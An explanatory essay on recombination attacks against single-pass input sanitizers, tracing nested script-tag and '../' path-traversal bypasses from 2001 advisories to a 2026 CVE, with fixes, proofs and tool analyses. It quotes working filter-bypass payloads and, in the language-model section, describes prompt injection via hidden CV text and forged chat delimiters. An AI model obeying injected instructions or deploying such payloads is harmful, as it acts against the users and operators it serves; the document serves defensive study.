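# Recombination attacks on single-pass input sanitizers, from cross-site scripting to language-model filters

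## What sanitizers do and how deletion can create a forbidden string

A sanitizer is code that changes untrusted input so that a later program can use it safely. Websites run sanitizers on comments, search terms, file names and most other user input, and some developers now put similar filters in front of language models. Many sanitizers search the input for forbidden text and delete it. A single-pass filter does this once and does not check its own output. An attacker can therefore send harmless-looking pieces that later join into the forbidden text, either because of the deletion itself or in a later program. This is called recombination, and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalog of software flaws run by the American non-profit MITRE, has listed it as *CWE-182* since 2006.

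### Injection

Sanitizers mostly guard against injection, which becomes possible when a program receives commands and data in one string and must work out from the string alone which part is which. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem back to early payphones. When a caller hung up, the phone sent the exchange a 2600 Hz tone over the same channel as the voice. A toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce that tone, so callers could phone for free by blowing it into the handset. The trick stopped working once the phone system carried its signals separately from the voice.

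In software the classic case is SQL injection. An application pastes a customer's search term into a database query written in the language SQL, a quotation mark inside the search term closes the term early, and the database runs the rest as part of the query. Three other kinds matter more for recombination:

- Cross-site scripting (XSS) means getting a website to deliver an attacker's script to another user's browser. For example, someone posts a comment with a script in it, and the browser of each visitor who opens the page runs the script.
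- Path traversal means using directory steps such as "../", which leads up one folder, to reach files outside the permitted folder. For example, a site that should serve files from one user's folder hands out the system's password file, because the requested name began with enough of those steps.
- Prompt injection is text in the data given to a language model that the model follows as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text ordering the recruiter's model to approve it.

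All of these remain common. XSS ranks first, SQL injection second and path traversal sixth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). Injection as a whole has more recorded vulnerabilities than any other category in OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025).

MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements in Output Used by a Downstream Component* defines injection in general terms and places the harm in a downstream component, a different program from the one that first handled the input. A sanitizer therefore has to predict how another program will read the text, and many of its failures happen because that prediction is wrong.

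### Four ways to handle forbidden text

When a sanitizer finds text that the later program must not receive, it can reject the input with an error. It can also escape the text, marking it so that the later program treats it as ordinary characters. For example, a sanitizer can double the apostrophe in O'Brien before the name goes into an SQL query. Alternatively, the sanitizer can delete the text and pass on the rest, or replace the text with a marker, a harmless character that takes its place.

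Rejection is the simplest to get right, but it turns away legitimate users whose input looks wrong. Escaping preserves all of the input, but the developer has to know the exact rules of the program that later reads it. GitHub's *Incomplete string escaping or encoding*, part of the documentation for a tool that scans source code for flaws, describes a typical mistake. A developer puts a backslash before each quotation mark but forgets to escape backslashes already in the input. An attacker's backslash then cancels the added one, and the quotation mark works as a command again.

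Developers like deletion because the page still loads and nobody has to deal with an error message. But of the four methods, only deletion joins characters that were separate in the input. Rejected input is not passed on, escaping adds characters, and a marker fills the gap unless the later program skips it.

The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard that assigns a number to every character, adopted this view gradually. Some versions before 5.2 let a program delete "noncharacters", code numbers that the standard will never assign to a character, and still claim to have preserved the meaning of the text. In 2018 the standard still listed filtering out as one way to handle a malformed sequence. Henri Sivonen of Mozilla objected in *Feedback related to taking security considerations into account in informative statements* (2018) that removing the sequence is more dangerous than reporting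 an error or replacing it with a marker, because in a format like HTML the text before and after can join into working program code. The *Conformance* chapter of version 17 gives only reporting an error and inserting a marker as examples, and strongly discourages silent removal in nearly the words that Sivonen proposed.

### A filter that deletes "cat"

A filter that only deletes the word "cat" can produce that word from the input "ccatat". It first compares the first three letters, "cca", with "cat". They differ, so it keeps the first "c" and moves on one letter. Letters two to four are "cat", so it deletes them and resumes at letter five. Only "a" and "t" remain, too few for a match, so it keeps both. The output is the first "c" followed by the last two letters, "at", which together spell "cat".

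The input contained "cat" exactly once, and the filter removed it. The deletion joined the letters on either side into a second "cat", but by then the scan had already passed the "c". If the filter had put a marker in the gap, the output would have been something like "c#at". A second pass would also have worked in this case, since it would have removed the new "cat" and left nothing.

A simpler mistake, which can look the same from outside, is to remove only the first occurrence of the forbidden text. MITRE's *CWE-792* gives a Perl example. The code is supposed to strip "../" from a user name before adding the name to the path "/home/user/", but it lacks the one-letter option that makes a Perl replacement apply to every match. Given "../../../etc/passwd", it removes one "../" and leaves two, which is enough to climb out of "/home/user/" and reach the password file. The remaining "../" sequences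 were already in the input rather than created by the deletion, so adding the missing option is a complete fix for this input.

Replacing every match in a single pass does not fix "ccatat", because the string contains only one "cat", and deleting it leaves another. GitHub's *Incomplete multi-character sanitization* gives Ruby examples in which forbidden text reappears even though the function replaces every match. GitHub recommends a well-tested library first. For developers who cannot use one, it suggests repeating the replacement until nothing changes, or deleting single characters, such as every "<" and ">", instead of whole tags.

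The suggestion about single characters works because an attacker can't split a single character around another copy of itself, as they can with "cat". A filter that deletes every "<" therefore leaves none behind. But deleting one character can still join its neighbors into a different forbidden string. In an example from MITRE's *CWE-179*, a script refuses any folder name that contains "..", then deletes every "~" because other scripts use that character to recognize user folders. The name ".~." passes the check and becomes ".." when the script deletes the "~".

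### Where the pieces join

In both "ccatat" and ".~.", the filter's own deletion joins the pieces. This kind of recombination is the easiest to find because the forbidden string appears in the filter's output.

A forbidden string can also form when a decoder runs after the filter. A decoder turns encoded text back into plain text, such as the "%3E" that stands for ">" in a web address. MITRE's *CWE-180* lists a real product that searched web addresses for "<" and similar characters before decoding them, so the encoded forms passed through. Tidying the text after the filter can cause the same problem. In 2010, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Considerations* illustrated this with a gateway that checks for the word "delete". The gateway lets "deXlete" through, where X stands for a noncharacter, and an internal process later removes the X. (The report has not been maintained since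 2014 and newer standards replace parts of it, but the example does not depend on those parts.) Repeating the gateway's check would not have helped, because the word forms only after the text has left the gateway.

Finally, the pieces can join in the program that reads the sanitized text. MITRE's list includes a database that, when it could not convert a character, also dropped the next one. If that next character was an escape added by a sanitizer, the database removed the protection. The stored text can look correct to a developer at every stage, because only the final program's interpretation differs from what the sanitizer's developer assumed.

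Cases of recombination differ in what the filter removed, what joined the remaining pieces, whether repeating the filter would have helped, and what fixed the problem. With ".~.", the script deleted the "~", which joined the dots. Repeating the deletion would not have helped because no "~" was left. The fix is to move the check for ".." to after the deletion. With "ccatat", the filter's own deletion also joins the pieces, but a second pass helps because it removes the "cat" that the first pass created. Knowing what joined the pieces is therefore not enough to tell whether a second pass would help.

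### Canonicalization before checking

The remedy for ".~." is one case of a wider rule that input should be checked after canonicalization, which converts different spellings or encodings of the same data into one standard form. For example, a path can include a detour through another directory, a web address can contain percent codes, and Unicode has several characters that programs may convert to an ordinary "<". A check that runs before canonicalization examines a spelling that the later program will never use.

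MITRE's example is a program that accepts a path only if it starts with "/safe_dir/". The path "/safe_dir/../" passes, but the program then converts it to standard form, in which the ".." cancels the folder before it and leaves "/", the top of the file system. The corrected version converts the path before testing it. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University has a parallel rule for text in Java. In SEI's faulty code, a check for angle brackets finds none because the input uses two small variants of them. Normalization (Unicode's form of canonicalization) then turns the variants into the ordinary "<" and ">". A companion rule, SEI's *Perform any string modifications before validation*, covers deletion. If code checks for a script tag and then removes noncharacters, the removal can create a script tag that was not there during the check.

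So a program should decode, canonicalize and clean first, check the result, and then use exactly the text it checked. MITRE adds that the program should not decode the same input twice. A second decoding after the check can produce characters that were not there when the check ran. Programs that break the rule check data, decode or expand it, and act on it without a new check, a sequence one can call a decode-then-execute chain.

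A developer can follow the rule only by knowing every later change to the text, including changes in other people's software. This is usually feasible for file paths, harder for browsers, and much harder for language models.

### Language models and their context

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of text and predicts what comes next, one token at a time. A token is a short run of characters, often a word or part of a word. The context is all the text the model uses to make a prediction: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents or web pages the application has fetched, and what the model has written so far. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an application writes a sentence asking for the most recent job title in a résumé, pastes the résumé after it, and sends both to the model as one string.

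Chat systems use chat delimiters, which are reserved strings or tokens, to mark where the system's, the user's or the model's text begins. The delimiters are part of the same sequence as the text they separate, so an attacker who can insert one into the data may be able to make that data look like a new message.

Experts disagree about whether this is the old injection problem again. Chen and colleagues think it is, and they propose separating instructions from data, as prepared statements do in SQL, and training the model to follow only the instructions. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the comparison dangerous. A database processes instructions and data differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token, so there may be no boundary for a defense to enforce. Chen and colleagues describe their system as not yet fully secure, which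 fits the more pessimistic view but doesn't prove that better training couldn't make it more secure.

A developer can look up the characters that have special meaning in SQL or HTML. No such list exists for a language model, because an instruction can be worded in countless ways, so David C warns against filters that block known phrases. Such a filter may remove every phrase on its list and still pass on pieces that the model treats as an instruction. Chat delimiters are an exception because they are fixed strings that a filter can match exactly, but a filter that deletes them in a single pass has the same weakness as the one that deletes "cat".

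## Nested script tags and directory paths, 2001 to today

By 2001, commercial security products had the same flaw as the filter that deletes "cat". Some companies sent their employees' web traffic through a gateway, a program between the company network and the internet that could delete scripts from web pages before they reached the browser. The security firm eDvice tested one of these gateways, Aladdin's eSafe Gateway 3.0, in May 2001.

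The test in eDvice Security Services' *Aladdin eSafe Gateway script filter bypass* (2001) had two steps. The testers first sent a page with an ordinary script through the gateway, which deleted the script and kept the rest of the page. They then put a complete script element, with only a space in it, inside the opening tag of another:

`<SCRIPT<script language="javascript"> </script> language="javascript">`

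The gateway deleted the inner element, and the two ends of the outer tag joined into `<SCRIPT language="javascript">`. The resulting page matched the one from the first step except for two capital letters. The gateway had removed the script from that earlier page, so a second pass would have removed this one too.

In August the firm published the same flaw in WEBsweeper 4.02, a gateway from Baltimore Technologies. This time the inner element split the word "SCRIPT" itself:

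`<SC<SCRIPT language="javascript"> </SCRIPT>RIPT language="javascript">`

eDvice Security Services' *Various problems in Baltimore's WEBSweeper Script filtering* (2001) also lists two other ways past the filter. One was an extra "<" before the tag, which WEBsweeper left alone although browsers still ran the script. The other was a tag written in an extended Unicode notation. Neither involves recombination, and repeating the filter would not have helped with them because it did not recognize the tags in the first place.

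eDvice notified Baltimore twelve days before publishing. For eSafe, its only advice was to stop relying on the gateway for HTML filtering until Aladdin fixed the problem.

### Nine characters that become three

Quick & Dirty PHPSource Printer was a small script that displayed the source code of WordPress plugins on a web page. Visitors chose a file by naming it in the web address. To keep them inside the permitted folder, version 1.0 deleted every "../" from the name. Woolley (2005) reported in *Directory traversal vulnerability in "Quick & Dirty PHPSource Printer" 1.0* that ".../...//" defeated this filter.

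On a Unix system that string is harmless, because "..." is just an unusual folder name. The filter makes it dangerous. It reads the nine characters from left to right, looking for "../":

| Characters compared | Text | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | "..." | No match, so it keeps character 1, a dot |
| 2 to 4 | "../" | Match, so it deletes all three |
| 5 to 7 | "..." | No match, so it keeps character 5, a dot |
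| 6 to 8 | "../" | Match, so it deletes all three |
| 9 | "/" | Too short to match, so it keeps the slash |

Characters 1, 5 and 9 remain and spell "../". By repeating the string several times, an attacker could reach the root of the file system and read the password file.

MITRE's *CWE-35*, which covers only this string, describes this process as two successive deletions. The first leaves "....//" and the second leaves "../". The filter then stops because it has removed every "../" in the original, though another pass would have removed the new one. In MITRE's example, a server that should only serve files from "/home/product/public/" opens "/home/product/secret.dat" instead.

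The repair took two attempts. Woolley proposed rejecting any name that contained "../" instead of deleting the sequence. The idea was sound, but the code he suggested checked whether a PHP search function had returned exactly "true". That function returns part of the text when it finds a match and "false" otherwise, so the new check let every name through, including those with a plain "../".

Another researcher, Chew Keong Tan, noticed this within a day and added that on Windows an attacker could also climb to parent directories with "..\". Kaf Oseo, who wrote the script, then changed the check to refuse any name containing "..", which covers both kinds of slash. In *Directory traversal in source.php not fixed*, Woolley (2005) acknowledged his error and suggested a faster version of the new check. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists version 1.1 and earlier versions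 as vulnerable in *CVE-2005-2169*.

### How MITRE classified the flaw

CVE numbers such as that one identify flaws in particular products, while CWE numbers identify kinds of flaw. MITRE took CWE-182, "Collapse of Data into Unsafe Value", from an earlier list called PLOVER. The entry covers any product that filters data in a way that reduces it to an unsafe value. This is a little broader than recombination, because the definition does not require separate pieces to join. MITRE refers readers to a 2006 textbook, *The Art of Software Security Assessment*, which uses the plainer term "character stripping vulnerabilities".

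The entry's examples include PHPSource Printer and WEBsweeper. MITRE describes the WEBsweeper example, CVE-2001-1157, as a script tag nested in another, but the summary in GCVE's *CVE-2001-1157* (2002) mentions only an extra "<" with some characters before the tag, and tags in Unicode. eDvice's original advisory is much clearer. NVD's *CVE-2001-0519* describes the eSafe flaw as "SCRIPT tags embedded within other SCRIPT tags", a closer match to the entry, but MITRE does not list it as an example.

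The other four examples all involve file paths, and they differ in interesting ways:

- In CVE-2005-3123, a program deleted both ".." and "//" from "/.//..//////././" and produced "/.././". Removing the ".." left a row of slashes between two single dots, and removing the slashes in pairs brought the dots together. Repeating only the first deletion before starting the second would not have helped, because the new ".." did not exist yet. Repeating the two together would have removed it.
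- In CVE-2002-0325, a web server deleted "./" from ".../...//" and was left with "...". One pass from left to right gives "..../", and it takes a second pass to reach "...", so this server may already have been repeating its filter. Some older versions of Windows treat "..." as two steps up. More passes would not have helped, since "..." contains no "./".
- In CVE-2002-0784, a web server blocked ".." but allowed variants such as "////./../.../". MITRE's explanation is conditional: if the server deleted every "/..", the result would be "////../".
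- In CVE-2004-0815, "/.////" collapsed into an absolute path, which starts at the top of the file system instead of in the current folder. An attacker therefore didn't need any "../" at all.

### Missed text and newly created text

MITRE has separate entries for filters that miss some of the forbidden text. CWE-792 includes the Perl filter that removes only the first "../". CWE-795 covers filters that check only a particular place, such as the start of the text or a fixed position. Its first example is a Perl filter that deletes "../" only at the start of a name, which fails on "../../../etc/passwd" just as the CWE-792 filter does.

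Both of these flaws let through forbidden text that was already in the input. With CWE-182, the forbidden text in the output is new, and the filter may have removed every copy that was in the input.

The two flaws need different repairs. Adding the missing option to the CWE-792 filter turns it into the filter that PHPSource Printer used, which ".../...//" defeats. So a developer who fixes the first flaw can still have the second.

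Repetition also works differently for a filter that checks only the start of a path. Repeated runs would delete all three steps from "../../../etc/passwd" but would never remove a "../" that comes after other text, so the filter could stop changing the path while forbidden text remained.

GitHub makes a similar distinction in CodeQL, its tool for scanning source code. One rule covers code that handles only the first occurrence of a character, such as a JavaScript function that is supposed to double every apostrophe in a database query but doubles only the first. Adding a "global" option like Perl's corrects this. A separate rule covers text that reappears even with that option on.

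### GitHub's rule for text that reappears

The second rule flags code that sanitizes input with a regular expression (a pattern for finding text) when the pattern matches several characters in a row and the code applies the replacement only once. GitHub's *Module IncompleteMultiCharacterSanitizationSpecific* shows that the JavaScript version has a category for patterns whose matches the code deletes, which joins the text on either side.

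The Ruby documentation has three examples, each with a different repair.

The first is a function that removes the marks at the start and end of HTML comments. If one mark is nested inside another, the deletion produces a new comment. GitHub repairs the function with a loop that repeats the replacement until the text stops changing. The loop always ends because each deletion shortens the text.

The second example removes script elements. Its input has almost the same structure as the one that defeated WEBsweeper in 2001:

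`<scrip<script>is removed</script>t>alert(123)</script>`

The function deletes the element in the middle, leaving `<script>alert(123)</script>`. GitHub suggests deleting every "<" and ">" instead, or using the Ruby library sanitize, which removes dangerous tags and attributes but keeps most safe tags.

The third example, about paths, contains a mistake. The printed code removes "../", which turns "/./.././" into "/././", a path that does not lead to a parent directory. The explanation says the result is "/../", which would be correct if the code removed "/../", with the leading slash. The general warning still holds, as PHPSource Printer shows. GitHub recommends fixing the code with a path-cleaning function from Facets, another Ruby library.

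GitHub rates the rule's precision as high, meaning most of the code it flags should have the problem. GitHub gives the flaw a security severity of 7.8 out of 10. The rule's tags refer to CWE entries on input validation, script injection and output escaping, but not to CWE-182.

MITRE is more cautious than GitHub about the loop. For paths, MITRE first suggests in its CWE-35 entry a built-in canonicalization function, such as realpath() in C, and presents the loop as an alternative. It warns against relying on the loop alone, because the filter may not look for every dangerous sequence.

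### Why deleting single characters is different

A filter that deletes every "<" and ">" leaves no angle brackets in its output, so a second pass would find nothing to delete. But a filter that deletes "../" in a single pass can leave "../" in its output, because it removes dots and slashes only where they form that sequence, and a deletion can join the remaining ones into a new "../".

Deleting single characters therefore blocks every forbidden string that contains a deleted character. It doesn't block the others, which is why deleting "~" could turn ".~." into "..". Text without angle brackets can also be dangerous if a page places it inside an existing tag or script, because the attacker doesn't need to open a new one.

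The method also destroys a lot of legitimate text. GitHub's function would turn its own script example into "scripscriptis removed/scripttalert(123)/script", which is harmless but of little use. It would also delete the "<" from a comment about mathematics and break any formatting the site wanted to allow. This damage is acceptable in a field for a person's name, but not in a blog post.

Deleting every slash or dot usually breaks too many legitimate paths. Without slashes, users can't name a file in a subfolder, and deleting them isn't sufficient on systems that also accept "\" as a separator. Deleting every dot would stop the "..", but it would also remove the dot before a file's extension. MITRE instead recommends an allowlist, which defines what the program accepts. For file names, it suggests accepting only a limited set of characters, with no separators and, if feasible, at most one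 dot.

### A case from 2026

Recombination still occurs in current software. FUXA is a web-based program for displaying and controlling industrial processes. Before version 1.2.11, an attacker could bypass its path filter with nested sequences such as "....//", according to NVD's *CVE-2026-25951*. That string is a shorter variant of the one from 2005 and has its own entry in MITRE's catalog. As GCVE's *CWE-34* explains, a filter that removes "../" can turn "....//" into "../". The filter deletes the third, fourth and fifth characters, leaving the first two dots and the last slash. A second pass would remove the result.

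The flaw in FUXA had more serious consequences than the one in PHPSource Printer, which only let attackers read files. In FUXA, an attacker could write files anywhere on the server, including the folder that holds the program's own scripts. When the server reloaded those scripts, it ran the attacker's code. OSV's *FUXA Affected by a Path Traversal Sanitization Bypass* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.6 out of 10. However, the attacker needed a FUXA administrator's account, so the main danger was that someone with such an account could take over the server FUXA runs on.

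GitLab's *CVE-2026-25951* (2026) describes the flaw as a way around a sanitization patch in the previous release. FUXA's developers had therefore recently changed this code, but their protection still failed against a kind of string that MITRE had documented years earlier. Version 1.2.11 fixes the flaw.

It is hard to say how common recombination is, because the number of records under CWE-182 is a poor guide. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classifies the FUXA flaw in *CVE-2026-25951* (2026) as ordinary path traversal, CWE-22, so a search for CWE-182 would miss it. GCVE's *Collapse of Data into Unsafe Value* listed only five records under CWE-182 in mid-2026. They include a crash caused by oversized headers in the web proxy Squid and a database flaw that let users get around restrictions on their network addresses, neither of which involves nested text.

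## Repeating a filter until nothing changes

A second pass would have stopped the nested strings that got past eSafe and PHPSource Printer. But an attacker can get past any fixed number of passes by nesting the forbidden text deeply enough. The loop that GitHub suggests therefore runs until the text stops changing. If the filter only deletes text, this loop always ends and leaves none of the forbidden words.

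### Why the loop ends

Let f(x) be the result of filtering the text x once. The loop computes f(x), then f(f(x)), and so on. It stops when it reaches a fixed point of f, which is a text y for which f(y) = y.

Suppose that f reads the text from left to right and deletes every copy of a forbidden word w that it finds. Let |x| and |w| be the number of characters in x and w. Then two things follow:

- The loop ends. Every pass that changes the text deletes at least one copy of w, which shortens the text by at least |w| characters. A text can't have fewer than zero characters, so at most |x|/|w| passes can change it. The next pass changes nothing, and the loop stops.
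- The final text doesn't contain w. If it did, the last pass would have deleted a copy, and the loop would have continued.

The toy string "cccatatat" shows the loop at work on the forbidden word "cat":

| Pass | Text before | Text after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "cccatatat" | "ccatat" |
| 2 | "ccatat" | "cat" |
| 3 | "cat" | empty |
| 4 | empty | empty |

The string has nine characters and the word has three, so at most three passes can change the text, and here all three do. Each pass deletes the only "cat" in the string, which creates the next one until the string is empty. A string of n copies of "c" followed by n copies of "at" needs n passes. A filter that stops after n − 1 passes would output "cat".

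One pass is always enough for a word that is a single character or one character repeated, such as "aa". The filter never deletes the characters between runs of "a", so two runs can't join.

The proof also works for a list of words, with the length of the shortest word in place of |w|. The program can delete the words one after another, but after any change it has to go through the whole list again. In CVE-2005-3123, for example, deleting "//" created a ".." after the program had finished deleting "..".

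WordPress, the blogging software, has used such a loop since version 2.8.1. The documentation for its `_deep_replace()` function gives the example of deleting "%0D", the percent code for a carriage return, from "%0%0%0DDD", which is nested three deep like "cccatatat". An ordinary replacement returns "%0%0DD", while the loop returns an empty string. The function counts its replacements and stops when a pass makes none, which for deletion is equivalent to comparing the text before and after each pass.

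Even this short function once had a bug that could make it run forever. The proof applies only to strings, but PHP lets a caller pass in other types of data. A WordPress developer, nacin (2010), fixed the bug by converting the input to a string before the loop starts.

### Loops that don't end, or end too late

The proof assumes that every pass that changes the text also shortens it, but escaping lengthens it. In HTML, "&" is usually escaped as "&amp;amp;", which itself contains an "&". A second pass escapes that "&" too, so the text grows with every pass and never reaches a fixed point. Repeated rewriting by a language model isn't guaranteed to reach one either, since the model can return something longer or different each time.

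Django, a Python web framework, has a function called strip_tags that removes HTML tags. In 2014 Django's developers made the function repeat its work. A year later, Django's *Security releases issued* reported that the loop could run forever, because a bug in older versions of Python sometimes made the text longer. The developers changed strip_tags to return the original input whenever the text grows, which ends the loop but may return text that still contains tags.

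Even a loop that ends can be slow enough to let an attacker tie up a server. Django (2024) fixed a case in which strip_tags took extremely long on large numbers of nested, incomplete HTML entities (codes such as "&amp;lt;" for "<"). The function now raises an error if it needs too many passes, with the limit set at 50 in Django's source code. In 2025 Django added a similar error for input with unusually many unclosed tags.

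If a text is still changing after 50 passes, strip_tags rejects it. A filter that simply runs 50 times would pass the text on, so an attacker could defeat it with an input that needs more than 50 passes.

### Reading the text only once

Repeated passes are slow on nested input because each pass reads all the remaining text to delete one "cat". With n copies of "c" followed by n copies of "at", the passes read 3n characters, then 3(n − 1), and so on, totaling 3n(n + 1)/2. That is 18 characters for "cccatatat", but about 150 million for a 30,000-character text. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work.

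A program can avoid this by building the output one character at a time. After adding each character, it checks whether the output now ends in a forbidden word and, if so, removes that word. The output is then a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at one end.

For "ccatat", the output grows to "ccat", which ends in "cat". The program removes those three letters and keeps the first "c". It then adds "a" and "t", completing another "cat", which it also removes. The output is empty, as it is after repeated passes, but the program has read each letter only once.

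The result never contains a forbidden word, because a word can only appear in the output when its last character is added, and the program checks after each addition. Removing the word returns the output to an earlier state that contained none. Each character is added once and removed at most once, so for a fixed list of words the running time grows in proportion to the length of the text.

The two methods can produce different texts. If the forbidden word is "aba" and the input is "aabababa", repeated passes leave "ab", while the stack leaves "ba". Neither result contains "aba". With "cat", the methods always produce the same text, because two copies of "cat" can't overlap.

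### Replacing with a marker

A filter that replaces each forbidden word with a marker usually needs neither a loop nor a stack. Suppose the marker is "#" and no forbidden word contains "#". Any forbidden word in the output would have to lie entirely between two markers, or between a marker and one end of the text. But the filter copied each of those stretches unchanged from the input after searching it, so none of them contains a forbidden word, and a second pass changes nothing.

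A marker can recreate the string it replaces. A filter that replaces "cat" with "c" turns "catat" into "cat", so it still needs a loop. A filter that replaces "a" with "aa" never reaches a fixed point on text containing an "a". A common marker, which Sivonen mentions, is Unicode's replacement character, U+FFFD.

### What the loop doesn't guarantee

The final text can depend on the order in which the filter deletes forbidden words. If the forbidden words are "ab" and "bc", deleting "ab" first from "abc" leaves "c", while deleting "bc" first leaves "a". Neither result contains a forbidden word. But if one program checks a file name and another cleans the same name in a different order before opening the file, the second program may open a file that the first never checked.

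Two filters commute if running them in either order always gives the same result. Deleting "ab" and deleting "bc" don't commute. Conditions under which order doesn't matter are known from constraint propagation, a technique for solving puzzles and scheduling problems by repeatedly ruling out possibilities. Apt, in *The Essence of Constraint Propagation*, proved that a set of functions reaches the same end point in any order, provided that none of them is left out forever and each has two properties:

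- It is inflationary, meaning that it only ever moves forward. In a sudoku, for example, a rule may cross out candidate digits but never restore them.
- It is monotonic, meaning that an input that starts at least as far along as another also ends at least as far along.

Deleting words is inflationary if "further along" means having had more characters deleted, but it isn't monotonic. For example, "b" is further along than "ab" because it is what remains after deleting the "a". A filter that removes "ab" reduces "ab" to nothing but leaves "b" unchanged, so "ab" ends up further along than "b". Deleting single characters is both inflationary and monotonic, and the order of the deletions doesn't affect the result.

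Joining two clean texts can also produce a forbidden word. "ca" and "t" both pass a filter for "cat", but a page that prints one directly after the other contains "cat". The same can happen when a program filters a long text in blocks and then rejoins them. So a program should join texts before filtering them. Taking one continuous piece of a clean text is safe, because any forbidden word in the piece would also have been in the whole text.

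The guarantee also covers only the exact words on the list. A loop that removes "cat" lets "CAT" through, and if a later program converts the text to lower case, the forbidden word appears. More passes wouldn't have helped, because the filter leaves "CAT" unchanged.

Django's developers were careful not to promise more than their functions could deliver. In Django's *Security advisory* on remove_tags, a function that deleted chosen tags in a single pass, they acknowledged that it failed on this nested input:

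`<sc<script>ript>alert('XSS')</sc</script>ript>`

Deleting the two inner tags joins the outer pieces into a working script element. Django's developers planned to retire the function rather than add a loop, because its name encouraged people to rely on it for security. Even for strip_tags, which does repeat its filtering, Django has advised since its 2014 *Security advisory* that the output should never be marked as safe without being escaped first.

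### Idempotence is not safety

A filter is idempotent if applying it twice always gives the same result as applying it once, so that f(f(x)) = f(x) for every x. The complete loop is idempotent because it always ends at a fixed point. A single pass that deletes "cat" is not idempotent, because it turns "ccatat" into "cat", which a second pass would delete.

If a filter that deletes every copy of the listed words it finds is idempotent, its output contains none of them, because another pass would change a text that still contained one. For filters in general, idempotence is neither sufficient nor necessary for protection. A filter that returns every input unchanged is idempotent but protects against nothing. Escaping "&" as "&amp;amp;" isn't idempotent, but escaping once can be exactly what a web page needs.

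Idempotent parts can also combine into something that isn't idempotent. Apt gives an example with two functions on whole numbers. One adds 1 to even numbers and leaves odd numbers alone, and the other adds 1 to odd numbers and leaves even numbers alone. Running either function twice is the same as running it once, but alternating between them increases the number forever.

### Checking sanitizers automatically with BEK

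Testing can show that a filter isn't idempotent, but it can't prove that a filter is, because there are infinitely many possible inputs. Hooimeijer, Livshits and colleagues solved this problem for a large class of sanitizers in *Fast and Precise Sanitizer Analysis with BEK* (2011). BEK is a small programming language for sanitizers that read a text character by character. Once a developer has translated a sanitizer into BEK, BEK can check some properties, including idempotence, for all inputs at once.

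BEK turns each program into a transducer, a machine with a fixed number of states. The machine reads a character, outputs zero or more characters and moves to its next state. One example program puts a backslash before each quotation mark unless the mark already has one. It needs only two states, which record whether the previous character was an unescaped backslash.

An ordinary transducer needs a separate rule for every character, which is impractical for Unicode. The class of "word characters" alone has 47,057 members. BEK's transducers are symbolic, so one rule can cover every character that satisfies a logical formula. A solver automatically checks whether any character satisfies a given formula.

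BEK tests idempotence by building a transducer that applies the sanitizer twice and checking whether it is equivalent to the original. It tests whether two sanitizers commute by combining them in both orders and comparing the results. If there is a difference, BEK produces an input that shows it. It can also work backwards from a dangerous string to check whether any input would make the sanitizer output that string.

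BEK can represent one pass, or any fixed number of passes, but not the loop. To clean a text with many copies of "c" followed by many copies of "at", a machine has to keep count of the "c"s, and a machine with a fixed number of states can only count up to a fixed limit. The loop's main guarantee doesn't need this kind of check, since the proof above already covers it.

Hooimeijer and colleagues summarized their results in three percentages, which come from two different samples:

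| Property | Result | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| The pair commutes | 12 of 42 comparisons (28.6%) | Seven versions of HTMLEncode |
| Idempotent | 19 of 24 (about 79.1%) | 17 Internet Explorer filters and 7 other programs |
| Reversible | 2 of 24 (8%) | The same 24 programs |

A sanitizer is reversible if one can always recover the input from the output, which helps with debugging. Deleting "cat" isn't reversible, because "dog" and "dcatog" both become "dog".

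HTMLEncode is a common function that escapes special characters for use in a web page. Four of the seven versions came from internal sources, and freelance programmers wrote the other three from a description in English. The 42 comparisons count each pair twice, so the 28.6% that commuted represents six pairs. All six came from a group of four versions that turned out to be equivalent, and a function always commutes with an exact copy of itself. No two versions that behaved differently commuted.

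The figure also leaves out the 17 filters from Internet Explorer 8. Hooimeijer and colleagues checked all 136 pairs and found only one in which both filters could act on the same text. Those two filters changed that text in the same way, so the order of the 17 filters didn't matter.

The share of idempotent programs depends just as much on the sample. All 17 Internet Explorer filters were idempotent, but only two of the other seven programs in the sample were. The 79.1% figure excludes seven versions of HTMLEncode, none of which was idempotent. Including them would lower the share to 19 of 31, or about 61%.

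These results also illustrate that idempotence is a poor guide to safety. Internet Explorer's filter as a whole could turn a harmless page into one with a working script, even though each of the 17 parts that the researchers modeled was idempotent. (They couldn't model four other parts, which had to store an unlimited number of characters.) The versions of HTMLEncode did better despite not being idempotent. The researchers adapted 28 attack strings from a public collection for use in ordinary HTML and inside a tag's attribute, and added some of their own. No input could make any of the seven versions output one of the strings for ordinary HTML. One version also blocked all the attribute strings, and the other six blocked 93.5% of them.

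The order in which sanitizers run can determine whether an attack succeeds. Google's CTemplate framework had one function that escaped text for JavaScript and another for HTML. Running the HTML function first prevented certain XSS attacks that the opposite order let through. An earlier analysis found that a large web application often ran the same sanitizer twice, although that sanitizer wasn't idempotent.

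BEK's checks took from seconds to a minute, but translating a sanitizer by hand could take several hours. *Certified Symbolic Transducer with Applications in String Solving* (Kan, 2025) formalizes symbolic transducers in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and uses them to analyze string replacements.

### Hand-written sanitizers on popular websites

Translating by hand is too slow for a survey of the web. In *Hand Sanitizers in the Wild* (2022), Klein, Barber and colleagues automated the process for sanitizers that run in the visitor's browser. They opened almost 877,000 pages across the 20,000 most popular websites in April and May 2021.

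Their modified version of Firefox marked every character that came from the page's web address, which an attacker can control by sending someone a link. It then recorded each operation on those characters until they reached a function that could run them as code. The researchers treated a sequence of operations as a sanitizer if it changed potentially dangerous characters.

A second tool, SemAttack, computed the set of all texts the sanitizer could output. If that set included a working attack for the place where the page used the text, SemAttack classified the sanitizer as insecure. It then worked backwards to find an input that would produce the attack, and the researchers tried that input on the real page with a harmless test function.

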